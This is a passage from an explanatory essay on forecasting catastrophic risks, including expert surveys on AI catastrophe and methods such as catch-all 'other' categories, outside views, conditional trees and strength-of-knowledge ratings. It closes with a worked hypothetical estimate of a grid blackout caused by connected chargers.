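In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work. The fivefold difference for 2100 therefore comes from a change in what AI can do, and the experts didn't have to name a particular disaster. Forecasters on both sides wrote that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a larger one could kill a tenth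 of humanity.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The superforecasters' high figure suggests that people with strong forecasting records do not simply dismiss harm from AI. The public's lower figure could reflect trouble picturing such events, but many other things could explain it.

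Some forecasters disagreed with those who found a catastrophe without AI hard to imagine, pointing to large risks that don't depend on AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so even then AI did not account for all of the risk.

### Keeping a place for "other"

The most direct way to allow for unimagined routes is to give them their own probability. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Critics of a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor accidents had complained that such a list can never be complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a final catch-all category, "other".

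They proposed to estimate this entry from experience. A type of accident that isn't on the list presumably hasn't happened yet, so Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how often such accidents occur from the years without one. Suppose similar reactors have run for a combined 2,000 years without an unlisted type of accident. If such accidents happened once every 500 reactor-years on average, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing none in that time. If they happened once every 10,000 reactor-years, the chance would be 82%. The record is therefore strong evidence against frequent unlisted accidents but only weak evidence against rare ones.

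This method works poorly for a new technology, which has no such record. It also gives no good way to estimate the damage. The entry for a burst pipe describes a known kind of accident, while "other" might be anything from a brief shutdown to the worst disaster in the industry's history. Garrick later wrote that incompleteness was the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Derbyshire and colleagues recommend continuing to move possibilities out of "other" and onto the list. That is good advice, but the probability of "other" should not fall to zero just because the list has grown.

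### The outside view

Taking the outside view means estimating from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the case being forecast. If 6 of 40 comparable medical devices reached hospitals within ten years of their first trial, a forecaster can start at 15% for the next device. The record includes any devices that succeeded by unexpected routes or failed because of unexpected obstacles, so the estimate allows for such surprises without the forecaster having to imagine them.

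Deciding which cases are similar is difficult. In the 2023 project, people who compared AI with most past changes expected slow progress, and people who compared it with the arrival of humans on new continents expected disaster. Both groups were taking an outside view. When reasonable comparisons lead to such different forecasts, forecasters should at least report several comparisons, because choosing one can hide most of the disagreement.

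The British economist G. L. S. Shackle argued that some decisions cannot usefully be compared with others. Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, explains that Shackle called a decision "crucial" if making it permanently changes the circumstances. Shell's decision to cut its refining capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s was crucial in this sense, since the company could not repeat it and count the results. Shackle's warning is fair, but Shell could still have learned something from other companies that had cut capacity in different circumstances.

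### Questions that can catch an unnamed route

A conditional tree links a distant outcome to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance and a certain warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. The forecaster would raise the disaster estimate to 30% if the sign appears and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. A sign that would raise the estimate to 90% but has almost no chance of appearing would be less useful, because the forecaster would probably learn almost nothing by 2030.

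In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

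The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because people on those websites often choose questions for their own interest, not as clues to something else. The factor of nine is also imprecise, since there were only eight raters. A question counts as informative if forecasters expect its answer to change their minds, whether or not it should. McCaslin and colleagues add that the process took a lot of work and suggest shorter interviews or help from language models.

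A tree can't include an event that nobody mentions, but it may still cover a route nobody imagined if that route passes through a listed event. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. Forecasters would notice this whether it happened through a software error, a coup or something nobody has thought of. Broad warning signs are therefore more useful for detecting unimagined routes than signs tied to one story.

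### Saying how much is known

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde) illustrates this with a woman invited to bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she has studied both players and thinks they are equally good. In the second, she knows nothing about the players. In the third, she has heard that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet she may be willing to bet only on the first.

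The economist John Maynard Keynes called this difference the weight of evidence. Risk analysts use a similar idea when they attach a strength-of-knowledge rating, such as strong or weak, to a probability. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest producing this rating by sorting the evidence about each important factor into three groups: what is known conclusively, what is known incompletely, and what might come from causes nobody has imagined yet. Planners would then judge the size of each group. They might rate their knowledge as strong for a mature product and weak for a new kind of business.

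The rating shows that a 2% estimate could easily change, and it may lead an organisation to gather more evidence before acting. But it depends on people's sense of how much they don't know, and an overconfident team will probably rate its knowledge as strong. It also doesn't determine what to do, since two companies could agree on "2%, weak knowledge" and one could build a second factory as a precaution while the other did nothing.

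Shackle wanted to avoid probabilities altogether. In his theory of potential surprise, people ask how surprised they would be, from not at all to completely astonished, if an outcome happened while they still saw the world as they do now. For each option, they then pick the possible gain and loss that most hold their attention, given how large and how surprising each would be, and compare the options by these pairs.

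Derbyshire sees an advantage in rating surprise instead of probability when a new possibility turns up. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a fourth possible outcome must take its share from the other three, whereas a person can find all four unsurprising without changing any earlier answer. Shackle called the idea that a catch-all category solves this problem an "insidious fallacy", because adding one only acknowledges that the list is incomplete. But a forecaster who has reserved 20% for "other" can move 5 percentage points of it to the new outcome and leave the named ones alone. The size of the reserve is a guess, though stating one seems better than implicitly giving unlisted outcomes no probability.

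Potential surprise has a more serious weakness here, because it records the feeling that may be misleading people. Those who can't imagine how something would happen will usually say that it would astonish them. The method also has no way to add up many small chances. Someone might be astonished if a particular one of forty storage methods worked, but should not be astonished if at least one of them did. Potential surprise is more useful for making people look at extreme gains and losses than for judging how likely these are.

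### One estimate, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a power company wants to estimate the chance that a problem with internet-connected car chargers and heat pumps will leave a million homes without power for more than a day by the end of 2040. It asks a grid engineer, a security specialist, an economist and a charger installer to separately list ways this could happen before anyone judges the ideas. The economist suggests that millions of chargers might respond to the same low price at once. That sounds harmless, and the group might have dismissed it in an early discussion.

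After merging the lists, the group has three routes. It estimates the chance of each step given the steps before it, then multiplies these chances along each row.

| Route | The trigger happens | It disrupts the grid | Repairs take more than a day | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers take control of devices | 30% | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| A faulty update switches devices together | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
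| Chargers all respond to a low price | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |

Adding the routes gives 6%, or 5.9% if they are independent.

Next, the group estimates the risk from routes that nobody named. It checks the company's old risk lists and finds that 5 of the last 20 serious failures had causes that weren't listed at the time. It therefore assumes that the named routes make up three quarters of the total risk. The named routes come to 6%, so the total is 8% and the unnamed routes get 2%. The chargers are newer than the equipment in the old lists, so the unnamed share could well be higher. If it were half, the total would be 12%.

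The company then hires outsiders to look for more routes. The group thinks the outsiders would miss a real one about half the time. The outsiders find nothing new, so by Bayes' rule the 2% reserve falls to about 1%, and the total is now 7%. If the outsiders had worked for only a day and would have missed a real route 90% of the time, the reserve would have fallen only to about 1.8%.

For an outside view, the group looks at countries with similar grids and devices, which have a combined 250 years without such a blackout. A 7% risk over 14 years is about 0.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of no blackouts in 250 years is still more than one in four, so the record doesn't contradict the estimate, though it would count strongly against an estimate of 50%.

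Finally, the group rates its knowledge as weak, mainly because nobody has tested whether attackers could switch enough devices at once to disrupt the grid. If the chance of that step were 80% instead of 40%, the probability of the first route would rise to 6% and the total from 7% to 10%. The company could learn more by testing a few thousand real chargers than by arguing about whether the reserve should be 1% or 2%.
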